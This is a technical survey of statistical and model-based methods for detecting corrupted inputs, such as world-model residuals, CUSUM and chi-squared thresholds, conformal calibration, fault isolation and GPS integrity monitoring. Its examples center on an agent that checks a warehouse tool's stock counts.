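A neural network can estimate its own expected error. *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition*, or AWARE, by Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026), monitors a robotic crane through cameras, without access to the crane's own sensors. Its network predicts the crane's next state and a standard deviation for each part of that state. The program divides each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation, averages the results over a short period, and calculates the Mahalanobis distance between these averages and a set of normal runs.

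AWARE also estimates the crane's physical properties, such as motor strength, and checks whether they have changed. On 240 real runs, which included collisions and weakened motors, it scored 26% better than the strongest alternative when all measurements came from cameras, but only 3% better with precise motion tracking. Beddow and colleagues excluded runs with blocked cameras or a load out of view, so the experiment tested whether AWARE could detect abnormal crane behavior but not whether it could detect false images.

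For images, many learned models predict a latent representation instead of individual pixels. An encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers, z. A second network predicts the next list from the current one and the robot's action. The residual is the difference between the predicted and actual lists. *LeWorldModel* (2026) uses 192 numbers per image. In its tests, the prediction error jumped when an object suddenly moved to a random place. An abrupt change of colour had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

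Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, found that the prediction error of V-JEPA 2, a large video model, depended on how a ball moved, not on whether the movement was physically possible. They rendered a ball falling towards either a solid platform or an opening, and in each case it either stopped at platform height or kept falling. Stopping is normal on the platform and impossible over the opening, but the model's average error was higher when the ball stopped in both settings.

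They then set one alarm threshold using separate scenes and applied it to new ones. The threshold flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every ball that came to rest on the platform. They also tested LeWorldModel and found that recolouring an object could raise the model's error more than giving it the wrong action, so a change in colour can produce a large latent residual. This is consistent with the earlier result because teleporting an object is a much larger disturbance than a mistaken action.

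Averaging over the whole image causes further problems. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) compared the error over a whole scene with the error at the place and time of an impossible event. For one early version of their model, the two measures led to different verdicts on 43 of 150 pairs of videos. The local measure alone was right on 24 of these and the overall measure alone on 19, so neither was clearly better. Both were wrong on another 60 pairs. A check could keep a separate residual for each region of the image, but it would not have the event's location in advance, as Xu and Cai did.

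Some learned models state their prediction as a probability distribution over possible states. They form one distribution before the observation arrives, the prior p, and another after taking it into account, the posterior q. Researchers often measure surprise as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(z) ln [q(z) / p(z)]

Suppose a robot's model gives a 90% chance that a door is open. If a camera image raises this to 95%, the surprise is about 0.02, but if the image lowers it to 10%, the surprise is about 1.76. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, the average surprise rose as the researchers added more noise to simulated driving sensors.

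Surprise measures how much an observation changes the model's belief, not how far the observation lies from the prediction. For the stock filter, the KL divergence is about 0.4 + (K / 2) d². With K = 0.8, the false report of 900 scores about 160, and the ordinary report of 805 scores 0.8. But if the filter gave almost no weight to new counts, K would be near zero and surprise would stay small even when the residual was enormous. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) describes a related problem in models that learn from accumulating data. Each new observation changes their beliefs less than the one before, so they can miss rare anomalies.

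*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (2023) compares two divergences instead of using a fixed cut-off. The first is between the belief after the observation and the prediction based on the agent's history. The second is between that same belief and a prediction made without the history. If the first is larger, the history has made the prediction worse, and the method treats the observation as novel.

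### Scoring the output of a tool

A software tool usually returns a record with several fields, and many of them can't be subtracted from a prediction. The natural residual is a list of the relations that the record violates. Suppose the warehouse tool returns a count of 900, a unit price of $20 and a total value of $16,000:

| Relation | Result |
|---|---|
| The product code matches the request | holds |
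| The date is today's | holds |
| The count fits the stock balance | violated by 100 units (20 standard deviations) |
| Count × price equals total value | violated by $2,000 |
| The count is within the shelf capacity of 1,200 | holds |

The number of violations is a poor score because one wrong figure can break several relations. In this example, an incorrect count could explain both violations. The list of violations should also record the size of each numerical gap, scaled where the relation is only approximate. Exact rules need no scaling, since even one mismatched product code is an error. If the total value is missing, the program should mark the relation that uses it as untested. Otherwise, an attacker could pass the check by leaving fields out.

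For fields that contain categories, the program can score a change by its probability. If two of 10,000 past orders marked "delivered" later changed back to "in transit", that change scores −ln(2 / 10,000), or about 8.5, while a common change scores close to zero. The program needs to assign a small minimum probability to changes that don't appear in the past data, because otherwise their score would be infinite.

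Engineers use similar lists to diagnose faults in machines. *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) describes turning a group of residuals into a row of zeros and ones, which the program compares with the pattern each known fault should produce. This works only if the check keeps the results separate instead of adding them into one score.

### Looking in the directions a fault can produce

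A fault that changes many numbers slightly can be hard to detect from the total size of the residual. Suppose a faulty scanner starts adding 2 units to the count of each of 100 products, whose residuals are independent with a standard deviation of 5. The sum of the squared, scaled residuals normally averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and the fault raises that average by only 16, or about one standard deviation. But because the fault shifts every count in the same direction, it raises the plain sum of the residuals by 200, which is four times that sum's standard deviation of 50.

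*ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to learned world models for robots that do not carry out motor commands correctly. A slipped joint may rotate every movement by 20 degrees, or a weak motor may shorten it. Such a fault misleads a planner that assumes the robot moves as commanded. ACTUS uses a trained model, mainly LeWorldModel, without changing its weights.

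The obvious statistic is the sum of the squared Mahalanobis distances over n steps, which Li, Yang and their co-authors call the residual energy. They prove that, for small faults, the expected change in energy mixes four effects:

- the model's existing bias
- an interaction between that bias and the fault
- a change in the size of the model's errors when the robot moves differently
- the contribution of the fault itself

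Only the last always increases with the fault. The energy can fall if a fault cancels the model's bias, or if a motor weakens, because the robot then moves less and its next position is easier to predict. Even without these effects, the energy adds up noise from every number in the latent representation, although the fault affects only a few directions.

To find those directions, ACTUS calculates what the model would have predicted if the robot had executed a slightly rotated or shortened command. The rates of change form a matrix J, with one column for each kind of fault. For a small fault δ, the residual is approximately

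r ≈ J δ + ε

where ε is the model's own error. ACTUS then projects the residual onto the columns of J, giving more weight to directions in which the model is usually accurate. Over n steps it adds up a score g and the information F that those steps carry about the fault:

- g = Σ Jᵀ S⁻¹ r
- F = Σ Jᵀ S⁻¹ J
- Λ = gᵀ F⁻¹ g / κ

Here S is again the covariance of the normal residual. The number κ is at least 1 and corrects for dependence between a learned model's errors from one step to the next. ACTUS raises an alarm when Λ is too large.

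Li, Yang and their co-authors also derive a detectability law, which predicts how well this will work before any fault occurs. It depends on the number of kinds of fault, q, and on one measure of signal strength:

λ = δᵀ F δ / κ

The probability that a window of data with the fault scores higher than one without it is approximately Φ(λ / (2√(q + λ))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.5 is no better than chance. With four kinds of fault (q = 4), λ = 3 gives a probability of 0.71. Four times as much data raises λ to 12 and the probability to 0.93, or makes a fault half the size as easy to detect as the original.

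In simulation, the measured probability was within 0.05 of the law's prediction for all 254 faults. The faults came from three environments, in which robots push a block, move between rooms or handle a cube. ACTUS scored up to 0.38 higher than the residual energy, which scored between 0.44 and 0.60 on the weakest faults, or roughly chance.

ACTUS also estimates the fault and adjusts later commands to cancel it. In the block-pushing task, this raised the success rate from 65.0% to 86.2%, compared with 87.3% for a robot without faults. In the cube task, it raised the success rate from 37.8% to 43.2%, compared with 52.0% without faults. Five methods that instead adapted the world model or added a learned correction to it gained at most 2.3 percentage points, and most made the results worse. The main tests combined data from 50 simulated episodes with the same fault, and a single robot would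 need much longer to collect that much data.

The physical test used an SO-101, a small robot arm with a fixed camera and a camera on its wrist. The researchers turned the base joint 10 degrees out of position without the arm's joint sensors registering the change. ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1 degrees from the wrist camera. Correcting for it reduced the median error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about the same as the arm's normal variation between repeated movements. Across 13 faults, the measured detection scores matched the predicted ones fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.84.

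The method has a limit that more data from the same session can't remove. Part of the model's error stays constant throughout a session, perhaps because of the lighting or a slightly moved camera, and it can look exactly like a fault. If this error varies between sessions with a standard deviation equivalent to 3 degrees of rotation, a real rotation of 2 degrees can never give λ above (2/3)² = 0.44. With four kinds of fault, the detection score then stays below about 0.55 however long the session lasts. Li, Yang and their co-authors avoid this problem on the real arm by using normal movements recorded in the same session as a reference. That works only if someone knows that the arm had no fault at the time.

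ACTUS detects faulty actuators, not false inputs. It assumes the camera is accurate and tests whether the robot carried out its commands. If someone turned an overhead camera by 10 degrees, the movements in the image would no longer match the commands, and ACTUS could attribute the mismatch to a faulty joint and try to correct a robot that was working properly.

The projection should also work for false inputs, as the scanner example suggests. A designer could list likely corruptions, such as a tilted camera or a sensor that reads 5% too high, and calculate how each would change the residual. The warning about session-to-session variation applies here too, because a false input smaller than the model's ordinary drift will look normal. An attacker, however, can choose a corruption that isn't on the list. ACTUS can flag disturbances outside its list by measuring the energy left after the projection,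 but this is again a total over many directions, so small changes are hard to see.

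## Setting the alarm threshold

The contract for the stock tool rejects a count that differs from the prediction by more than 12 units, which is three standard deviations of the ordinary unrecorded changes. Whether that limit is sensible depends on how often correct counts would exceed it and how harmful a false alarm is compared with a missed error.

### Testing one reading at a time

The simplest test uses only the latest reading and raises an alarm when the scaled, squared residual d² exceeds a threshold T. If the model is right and the errors are Gaussian, d² has a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can choose a false-alarm rate A and calculate the threshold that gives it. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, give the formula

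T = 2 P⁻¹(m/2, 1 − A)

where m is the number of independent residuals and P⁻¹ is the inverse of the regularized lower incomplete gamma function, which statistics software includes.

The stock count has one residual, so m = 1. A false-alarm rate of 1% gives T = 6.63, or a limit of 10.3 units. The 12-unit limit corresponds to T = 9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.27%. Engineers often state the false-alarm rate as an average run length, the average number of checks before an alarm. With no fault, the average run length is 1/A, or about 370 checks for the 12-unit limit.

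This test is slow to catch small, lasting errors. Suppose a thief takes 4 units a day and keeps them off the shipping record, which shifts every residual by one standard deviation. Each day the residual has only a 2.3% chance of passing the limit, so the alarm takes 44 days on average, by which time the thief has taken 176 units.

### Adding up small deviations

The windowed chi-squared test adds up d² over the last ℓ readings. If the residuals are independent, the sum also has a chi-squared distribution, and the same formula gives the threshold with mℓ in place of m. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (Tunga, Murguia and Ruths, 2017) calculates thresholds for a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The threshold is 7.81 for a single reading, 21.03 for a window of 4 (5.26 per reading) and 179.58 for a window of 50 (3.59 per reading).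 The average of d² for three healthy sensors is 3, so a long window can detect a much smaller sustained increase in d² than a single reading can.

The drawback is that a new error shares the window with many older, normal readings. Neighbouring windows also overlap, so false alarms come in clusters. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, one check in 20 still raises an alarm on average, but the clusters start more than 20 checks apart on average.

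A cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, has no fixed window. It keeps two running totals of the scaled residual z = r/σ, where σ is the standard deviation:

- upper sum: C⁺ = max(0, previous C⁺ + z − a)
- lower sum: C⁻ = max(0, previous C⁻ − z − a)

The test raises an alarm when either sum exceeds a limit h. It subtracts the allowance a at every step, so ordinary variation keeps bringing the sums back to zero, while a lasting shift makes one of them grow.

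*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows this on 15 simulated readings whose average rises after the seventh. The next five readings were 1.95, 1.89, 1.86, 1.14 and 1.43 standard deviations above normal, all well below three. With an allowance of 0.5, the upper sum rose from 0.14 to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, passing the limit of 5 on the fifth of these readings.

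In *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends tuning a CUSUM by choosing the smallest lasting shift worth catching and setting the allowance to half of it. An allowance of 0.5 targets a shift of one standard deviation. A 1986 proof by George Moustakides supports this rule by showing that the CUSUM has the best possible worst-case delay in detecting a shift of twice the allowance (*A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods*, 2021).

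The limit h then determines the false-alarm rate. No simple exact formula exists, but *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) uses an approximation by David Siegmund. For one of the two sums and a shift of δ standard deviations,

average run length ≈ (e<sup>−2Δb</sup> + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²), with Δ = δ − a and b = h + 1.166

With a = 0.5, h = 5 and no shift, Δ = −0.5 and b = 6.166, so each sum raises a false alarm about every 938 checks on average. Together, the two sums raise one about every 469 checks. With a shift of one standard deviation, Δ = 0.5 and the average delay is 10.3 checks. The textbook and the software company SAS both give the exact figures as 465.44 and 10.38.

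The SAS tables also give results for other limits. With h = 4, the test raises a false alarm every 168 checks on average and catches the shift in 8.4. With h = 6, it raises a false alarm every 1,277 checks and catches the shift in 12.4. Raising h by 1 therefore makes false alarms almost three times rarer and delays detection by only two checks, which is worthwhile if the agent can wait.

With several sensors, the designer can run a CUSUM on d² instead. Murguia and Ruths subtract a bias b at each step. The bias must be larger than m, the average of d² when nothing is wrong, because a smaller one would let the sum climb to the limit without any fault. To find the limit, they divide the range below it into small intervals and calculate a matrix R of the probabilities of moving between intervals in one step. The average run length is the first entry of (I − R)⁻¹**1**, where I is the identity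 matrix and **1** is a column of ones. They adjust the limit until the average run length equals 1/A.

Squaring discards the sign of the residual, so a residual that alternates between +1.5 and −1.5 counts as much as one that stays at +1.5. For a single quantity such as the stock count, the signed version is the better choice. (Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, instead count how often d² falls above or below a reference value, to expose small manipulations that stay within the threshold.)

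### Comparing the tests on the stock count

The textbook's run lengths convert directly to units of stock. The last column is for a CUSUM that starts halfway to its limit, which is meant for use just after an alarm, when the repair may not have worked.

| Units missing per day | Three-standard-deviation rule | CUSUM (a = 0.5, h = 5) | CUSUM with head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 days | 465 days | 430 days |
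| 2 | 155 | 38 | 29 |
| 4 | 44 | 10.4 | 6.4 |
| 8 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 12 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The CUSUM catches the thief who takes 4 units a day after about 42 units are gone instead of 176, and it raises fewer false alarms. The difference can be just as large on real records. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) examined escalator maintenance data in which the times between faults and the repair times had become shorter. The CUSUM signaled the change by the 16th record, even with its limit set for one false alarm in about 3,000 records. A single-reading test never detected the change, even when set to give one false alarm every 50 records.

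These figures are for errors that last. An agent also has to catch a single wrong value before acting on it, and the CUSUM is weaker at this. A single count that is off by 16 units, or four standard deviations, adds only 3.5 to a sum that has to exceed 5. The single-reading rule would probably catch it.

The usual solution is to run both tests, which together raise at most one false alarm per 206 checks on average (1/370 + 1/465). Widening the single-reading limit to 3.5 standard deviations, or 14 units, restores the average interval between false alarms to about 380 checks. Adding more rules without widening the limits makes false alarms much more frequent. The Western Electric rules, for example, add alarms for patterns such as a long run of readings on one side of the average. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) reports that adding them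 to the three-standard-deviation rule cuts the average interval from 370 checks to about 95.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a false-alarm rate of 0.27% can produce more false alarms than real ones, because most readings are correct. Suppose 1 reading in 10,000 is corrupted and the check catches 95% of corrupted readings. Out of a million readings, 100 are corrupted and the check catches 95 of them. It also raises about 2,700 false alarms on the 999,900 correct readings, so only about 3.4% of all alarms are real.

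*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes this calculation for software that detects break-ins to computer networks. It assumes a small office whose computers log a million records a day, 20 of them from intruders. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits how useful such a system can be more than the detection rate does, because staff who see mostly false alarms soon learn to ignore all of them. The number of intrusions is an estimate, but the conclusion holds for any rare event.

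Raising the threshold makes each alarm much more likely to be real. In the stock example, a 12-unit limit catches 95% of errors of about 18.6 units. A 15.6-unit limit catches 77% of them, but it also cuts the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 10,000. The share of alarms that are real then rises from 3.4% to about 45%.

A second check can do even better if its errors are independent of the first check's errors, which rules out two checks that rely on the same database. Each alarm multiplies the odds that the reading is corrupted by the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which here is 0.95 / 0.0027 = 352. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, so one alarm brings the probability to 3.4%. A second alarm from an equally good, independent check brings it above 90%.

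False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent makes 50 tool calls and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

or about 40%. At 0.27% per call it is 13%, but if the check tests five separate relations on every call, it rises to 49%. To keep the chance for the whole task near 1%, each of 50 tests can have a false-alarm rate of only 0.02%, which means a limit of about 3.7 standard deviations. The same arithmetic applies to any filter that runs on every call, including detectors of prompt injection (instructions hidden in data that a language model reads).

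This calculation assumes that false alarms are independent. If one out-of-date figure sets off several tests, the false alarms are concentrated in fewer tasks, with several in each.

### When the calculated rate is wrong

The thresholds so far assume Gaussian residuals. Stock losses may not fit that assumption, because on most days almost nothing breaks and occasionally a whole pallet falls. Suppose the residuals instead follow a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails, and the standard deviation is still 4 units. Correct counts then exceed the 12-unit limit 1.17% of the time, causing a false alarm every 85 checks on average instead of every 370.

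*Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) points out that a CUSUM tuned for Gaussian data may have a run length much shorter or much longer than intended, depending on the true distribution. If the run length is much longer, the test is less sensitive than its designer believes.

Averaging reduces the problem, because averages of several readings are closer to Gaussian than the readings themselves. In *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (2026), a test that used averages of five readings came within 0.2% of its intended run length on data with the same heavy-tailed distribution. But an agent that has to decide on each reading as it arrives can't wait to collect five.

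When the noise distribution is known but not Gaussian, the designer can recalculate the threshold. Hashemi and Ruths (2019), in *Generalized chi-squared detector for LTI systems with non-Gaussian noise*, describe the noise as a mixture of Gaussian curves and calculate the mixture the residual should follow. Their example uses a threshold of 0.75, which is lower than anyone would use in practice. The standard formula gives a false-alarm rate of 39% at that threshold, while their method predicted 47.8% and a simulation gave 48.4%. The exact calculation involved 6¹⁰ curves, or about 60 million, but so many were nearly identical that 282 were enough.

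Correlated errors are especially a problem for tests that add up evidence. If breakages rise during a busy week, the residuals tend to err in the same direction for days, and a CUSUM adds them up as if each were new evidence. If the correlation between residuals is 0.5 at one step apart and halves with each further step, the variance of a long sum is three times what it would be if the residuals were independent. The single-reading test keeps its overall false-alarm rate, but its false alarms come in clusters. Qiao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical and Algorithmic Advances in Machine Learning for Statistical Process Control*, note that frequent measurement makes this kind of dependence common in factories.

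With the plain stock equation, counting errors make successive residuals correlated. If staff count 6 units too many today, today's residual is 6 too high and tomorrow's is 6 too low. A well-tuned Kalman filter removes much of this correlation.

Legitimate changes can also invalidate the calculation. *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data* simulated tests tuned for a run length of 400. Run lengths ranged from 267 to 443 for versions that treated the normal rate of cases as constant, but stayed close to 400 for those that adjusted for known risk factors. The warehouse's model should therefore include predictable variation, such as busy seasons.

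Rare events need the same treatment. If the annual stock count corrects the records by 60 units, the residual is 15 standard deviations. A threshold high enough to let that pass would make the check useless for the rest of the year, so the company should account for the stock count in the model and leave the threshold unchanged.

### Calibrating on past residuals

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from past residuals without assuming any particular distribution. It works as follows:

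1. Collect n residuals from readings known to be correct, which the designer did not use to build the model.
2. Ignore their signs and sort them from smallest to largest.
3. Choose a false-alarm rate A, and use the residual in position (n + 1)(1 − A), rounded up, as the threshold.

With 999 residuals and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 990th smallest residual. If the new reading is correct and comes from the same conditions as the others, its residual is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined order, so it has at most a 1% chance of landing in the top ten, above the threshold. This holds only if the readings are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probabilities. The world model doesn't have to be accurate, though a poor model gives large residuals and so a high threshold.

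A low false-alarm rate requires a lot of data. For a rate of 0.27%, the formula requires at least 370 correct readings, and with that minimum the threshold is the largest residual among them. *An Approach to Statistical Process Control* (2019), which also ranks new readings against a reference sample, gives the same minimum for a single-reading test with a run length of 370. A CUSUM based on ranks can raise an alarm with as few as 7 to 14 reference readings because it doesn't depend on one extreme value, but a dependable threshold takes more.

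The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration samples the company might have drawn. With 999 residuals and a target of 1%, the long-run false-alarm rate for any one sample will usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. The guarantee also averages over products, so if the company pools its residuals, slow-selling products may almost never raise a false alarm while fast-selling ones raise them far more than 1% of the time. Calibrating each group of products separately solves this but leaves less data for each.

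Nothing in the guarantee concerns the detection rate. A check that raises an alarm at random on 1% of readings satisfies it too.

When conditions shift, the guarantee no longer applies. Suppose the company calibrates in quiet months, when residuals have a standard deviation of 4 units, and sets a limit of 12. In December more goods move and the standard deviation rises to 6. The limit is now two standard deviations instead of three, and the false-alarm rate goes from 0.27% to 4.6%.

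Some versions of the method raise the threshold after too many alarms and lower it after too few. This can keep the overall alarm rate near its target as conditions drift, but it doesn't distinguish a busy December from growing theft. If a thief slowly steals more, the threshold can rise with the thefts, much as the model in the earlier example learned to expect losses.

Corrupted calibration data causes similar damage. With 999 residuals and a 1% target, only nine lie above the threshold, so an attacker who plants ten very large residuals in the sample can set the threshold at the smallest of the ten. The company should check its calibration readings by hand, or at least those with the largest residuals.

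### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A false-alarm rate of 1% or 0.27% is a convention. SAS describes an alternative called economic design, in which the designer chooses the settings that minimise the long-run average cost. For a single reading, the calculation compares the cost of two mistakes. Holding an action on a correct reading costs C<sub>f</sub>, and acting on a corrupted one costs C<sub>m</sub>. If a share π of readings is corrupted, holding is cheaper when

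f₁(r) / f₀(r) > (1 − π) C<sub>f</sub> / (π C<sub>m</sub>)

where f₁(r) and f₀(r) are the probability densities of the residual r for corrupted and correct readings.

Suppose 1 count in 10,000 is corrupted, the errors are always 20 units in either direction, and a false alarm costs $20 of staff time for a recount. A wrong order costs $500 if the company can return the goods and $50,000 if it can't. The cheapest thresholds are then:

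| Order | Threshold | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returnable | 15.3 units | 0.012% | 88% |
| Not returnable | 11.7 units | 0.35% | 98% |

The agent can compute the residual once and compare it with the threshold for the action it is about to take. If the count differs from the prediction by 14 units, the agent can go ahead with a returnable order but should hold a non-returnable one. Over 10,000 non-returnable orders, the stricter threshold would cost about $1,640 in recounts and expected losses, compared with about $6,140 for the looser one.

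The stricter check's alarms are worth having even though most are false. A $20 recount is worth its cost if it has more than a 0.04% chance of preventing a $50,000 loss. For the returnable order, the chance has to be nearly 4%. The number of false alarms a company should tolerate therefore depends on what the agent is about to do. Axelsson's warning that staff may start ignoring alarms is a reason to consider more than the cost of the recount.

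Making the loss a hundred times larger moved the threshold by less than one standard deviation, because Gaussian probabilities fall off steeply. A stricter threshold also does little to catch small errors. At 11.7 units, the check would miss more than four in five errors of 8 units. The company needs a more precise model or a second source of information for any irreversible action that an 8-unit error could ruin.

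π is the least reliable number in the calculation. A company can estimate how often its staff miscount, but it can't learn much from past records about how often someone will falsify a count. An attacker is also likely to choose the orders where a false report is most profitable. If 1 in 1,000 counts behind non-returnable orders were corrupted instead of 1 in 10,000, the best threshold would fall to 9.8 units. That figure assumes errors of 20 units, but an attacker who knows the threshold can keep the error just below it.

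## Finding which input is wrong

A single residual can show that the figures don't fit together, as in the stock example, but not which of them is wrong. The designer needs several residuals to find the wrong one.

### Reading the pattern of alarms

A structured residual leaves out some inputs, so errors in those inputs can't affect it. If each residual leaves out different inputs, the pattern of alarms can show which input is faulty.

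Suppose the company also gives its purchasing agent the suppliers' invoices, which state how many units they delivered. Staff have confirmed yesterday's stock by hand, so that figure is not in doubt. The program calculates three residuals:

- A = today's stock − (yesterday's stock + receiving log − shipping log)
- B = receiving log − invoices
- C = today's stock − (yesterday's stock + invoices − shipping log)

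Engineers record which errors trigger which residuals in a table called a fault signature matrix:

| False input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving log | alarm | alarm | no alarm |
| Invoices | no alarm | alarm | alarm |
| Today's stock reading | alarm | no alarm | alarm |
| Shipping log | alarm | no alarm | alarm |

In the earlier example, yesterday's stock was 830, the receiving log shows 120, the shipping log shows 150 and the warehouse tool reports 900, so A = 100. If the invoices add up to 220, then B = −100 and C = 0, so the receiving log is missing a delivery and the count of 900 is right. If the invoices add up to 120, then B = 0 and C = 100, so either the stock reading or the shipping log is wrong.

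The table shows which of three figures for the goods received disagrees with the other two. The receiving log gives one figure, the invoices give another, and the stock balance implies a third (today's stock − yesterday's stock + shipments). Each residual compares two of these figures. The stock reading and the shipping log affect only the implied figure, so the table can't distinguish an error in one from an error in the other. C always equals A + B, so it adds no information, but it makes the pattern easier to read.

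To tell a false stock reading from a false shipping log, the company can add a residual D, which compares the shipping log with the carrier's records. A false shipping log then triggers A, C and D, while a false stock reading triggers only A and C. But if D misses the error, a false shipping log still looks like a false stock reading. To avoid this, the company can add a residual E, which balances the stock using the receiving log and the carrier's records. Of D and E, a false stock reading triggers only E and a false shipping log triggers only D, so the program can tell them apart without treating the absence of an alarm as evidence.

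Small errors can produce incomplete patterns. Suppose B = 12, A = −10 and C = 2. A and C are within the 12-unit limit, so only B raises an alarm, and the table has no row for that pattern. But the sizes of the residuals still help. If the receiving log is wrong, the day's unrecorded changes are given by C and total 2 units. If the invoices are wrong, they are given by A and total −10. With a standard deviation of 4 units, a change of 2 is about 20 times as likely as a change of −10, so the receiving log is more likely to be wrong, unless invoices are wrong far more often.

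### More residuals from the same sensors

An additional residual can sometimes improve fault isolation without another sensor. *Design and Selection of Additional Residuals to Enhance Fault Isolation* (Ng, Frisk and Krysander, 2020) gives an example in which a command drives one quantity, which drives another, and each quantity has its own sensor. Residual r<sub>1</sub> compares sensor 1 with a prediction from the command, and r<sub>2</sub> does the same for sensor 2. These two residuals can't rule out a faulty command, because the command affects both. A third residual, r<sub>3</sub>, compares sensor 2 with a prediction from sensor 1, without using the command. A faulty command then triggers r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>2</sub>, a fault in sensor 1 triggers r<sub>1</sub> and r<sub>3</sub>, and a fault in sensor 2 triggers r<sub>2</sub> and r<sub>3</sub>.

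Isolating a fault is harder in real machines. Ng and his co-authors simulated 11 faults in a turbocharged petrol engine with seven sensors and one residual for each. By their measure, an error in the throttle position was the only fault these residuals could isolate from all the others. That error triggered none of the seven residuals, so the check would not have detected it. Recombining the same readings gives 441 other possible residuals, from which an algorithm selected 14. The throttle error triggered five of those 14.

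A designer can look for such residuals by counting equations and unknowns. A tutorial for the Fault Diagnosis Toolbox, a software package, uses an electric motor as an example. One equation relates the motor's torque to its speed, and two more give the expected readings of the torque and speed sensors. The three equations have only two unknowns, torque and speed, so one equation is left over for a check. The resulting residual doesn't use the motor's current, so a faulty current sensor can't affect it.

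### Banks of observers

When the world model describes changes over time, the designer can run several observers side by side, each of which leaves out a different sensor. Suppose a cart has a laser that measures its position, a counter on its wheels and a speed sensor, and the laser reading suddenly jumps by 2 metres. The observers that use the laser have large residuals at that moment. The observer that leaves it out does not, because the wheel counter and the speed sensor still agree. (A robot can make a similar choice among its sensors by measuring how much each one surprises its learned model.)

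The designer can also build one observer per fault, each responding only to its own fault, as Venkateswaran and Kravaris describe. Their simulated reactor could have a fault in its cooling system or in a chemical sensor, and the right response depends on which of the two is faulty.

These banks grow quickly when several sensors can be false at once. If any two of ten sensors may be false, the designer needs 45 observers, one to leave out each possible pair. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) point out in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that this approach therefore suits only small systems.

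*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) reduces the work by running only one observer per sensor. Each observer estimates whatever part of the state its sensor can reveal. A separate program calculates a candidate state from the estimates of every combination of eight sensors, again 45 in total. For each candidate, it counts how many of the ten sensors disagree by more than noise could explain, and it keeps the candidate with the fewest disagreements. Each combination therefore requires only a short calculation instead of a continuously running observer.

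### Satellite navigation

GPS receivers in aircraft have checked their inputs in this way since the 1990s. A receiver measures its distance to each satellite from the travel time of a radio signal. It must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring, or RAIM, uses any additional satellites to test whether the distances agree.

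RAIM needs five satellites to detect a fault and six to exclude the faulty satellite, according to *Chapter 1. Air Navigation* of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots. A barometric altimeter, which works out height from air pressure, can replace one satellite in either case.

With five satellites, a receiver has one more measurement than unknowns, so a false distance leaves a residual. But if the receiver drops any one satellite, the remaining four distances determine a position with no extra measurement to check it, so the receiver can't tell which satellite is wrong. With six, it can identify the faulty satellite because the remaining five distances agree only when that satellite is dropped.

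The satellites' positions in the sky and the precision of the distances also matter. The US National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives estimates for aircraft approaching six US cities with 21 satellites working. The estimates assume that the US government isn't deliberately degrading civilian signals, as it did until 2000. A standard receiver could reliably detect a position error of more than about 560 metres 94.7% of the time, but could identify the faulty satellite only 68.0% of the time. Adding an altimeter raised these figures to 99.1% and 91.1%.

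With only five satellites in view, even a receiver designed to exclude faults can only detect them (FAA, 2009). Receivers also give different messages when they find an inconsistency and when they have too few satellites to run the test. An AI agent's check should make the same distinction, so that an untested input is not treated as having passed.

### How many false sources a check can handle

The satellite numbers follow a general rule. Suppose at most q sources are false, and any n correct sources are enough to determine the state. The check then needs n + q sources to detect the error and n + 2q to identify the false ones:

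| Case | Sources to detect | Sources to identify |
|---|---|---|
| One quantity, one false source (n = 1, q = 1) | 2 | 3 |
| One quantity, two false sources (n = 1, q = 2) | 3 | 5 |
| GPS, one false satellite (n = 4, q = 1) | 5 | 6 |
| GPS, two false satellites (n = 4, q = 2) | 6 | 8 |

Lee and colleagues prove a version that doesn't assume the sources are interchangeable. Detection requires that the remaining sources still determine the state after any q are removed, and identification requires the same after any 2q are removed.

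The proof for detection is by contradiction. Let p be the total number of sources, and suppose false readings go unnoticed. Then some wrong state fits all p readings. The true state fits the readings from the correct sources, of which there are at least p − q. Both states therefore fit those readings, which can't happen if p − q sources are enough to determine the state.

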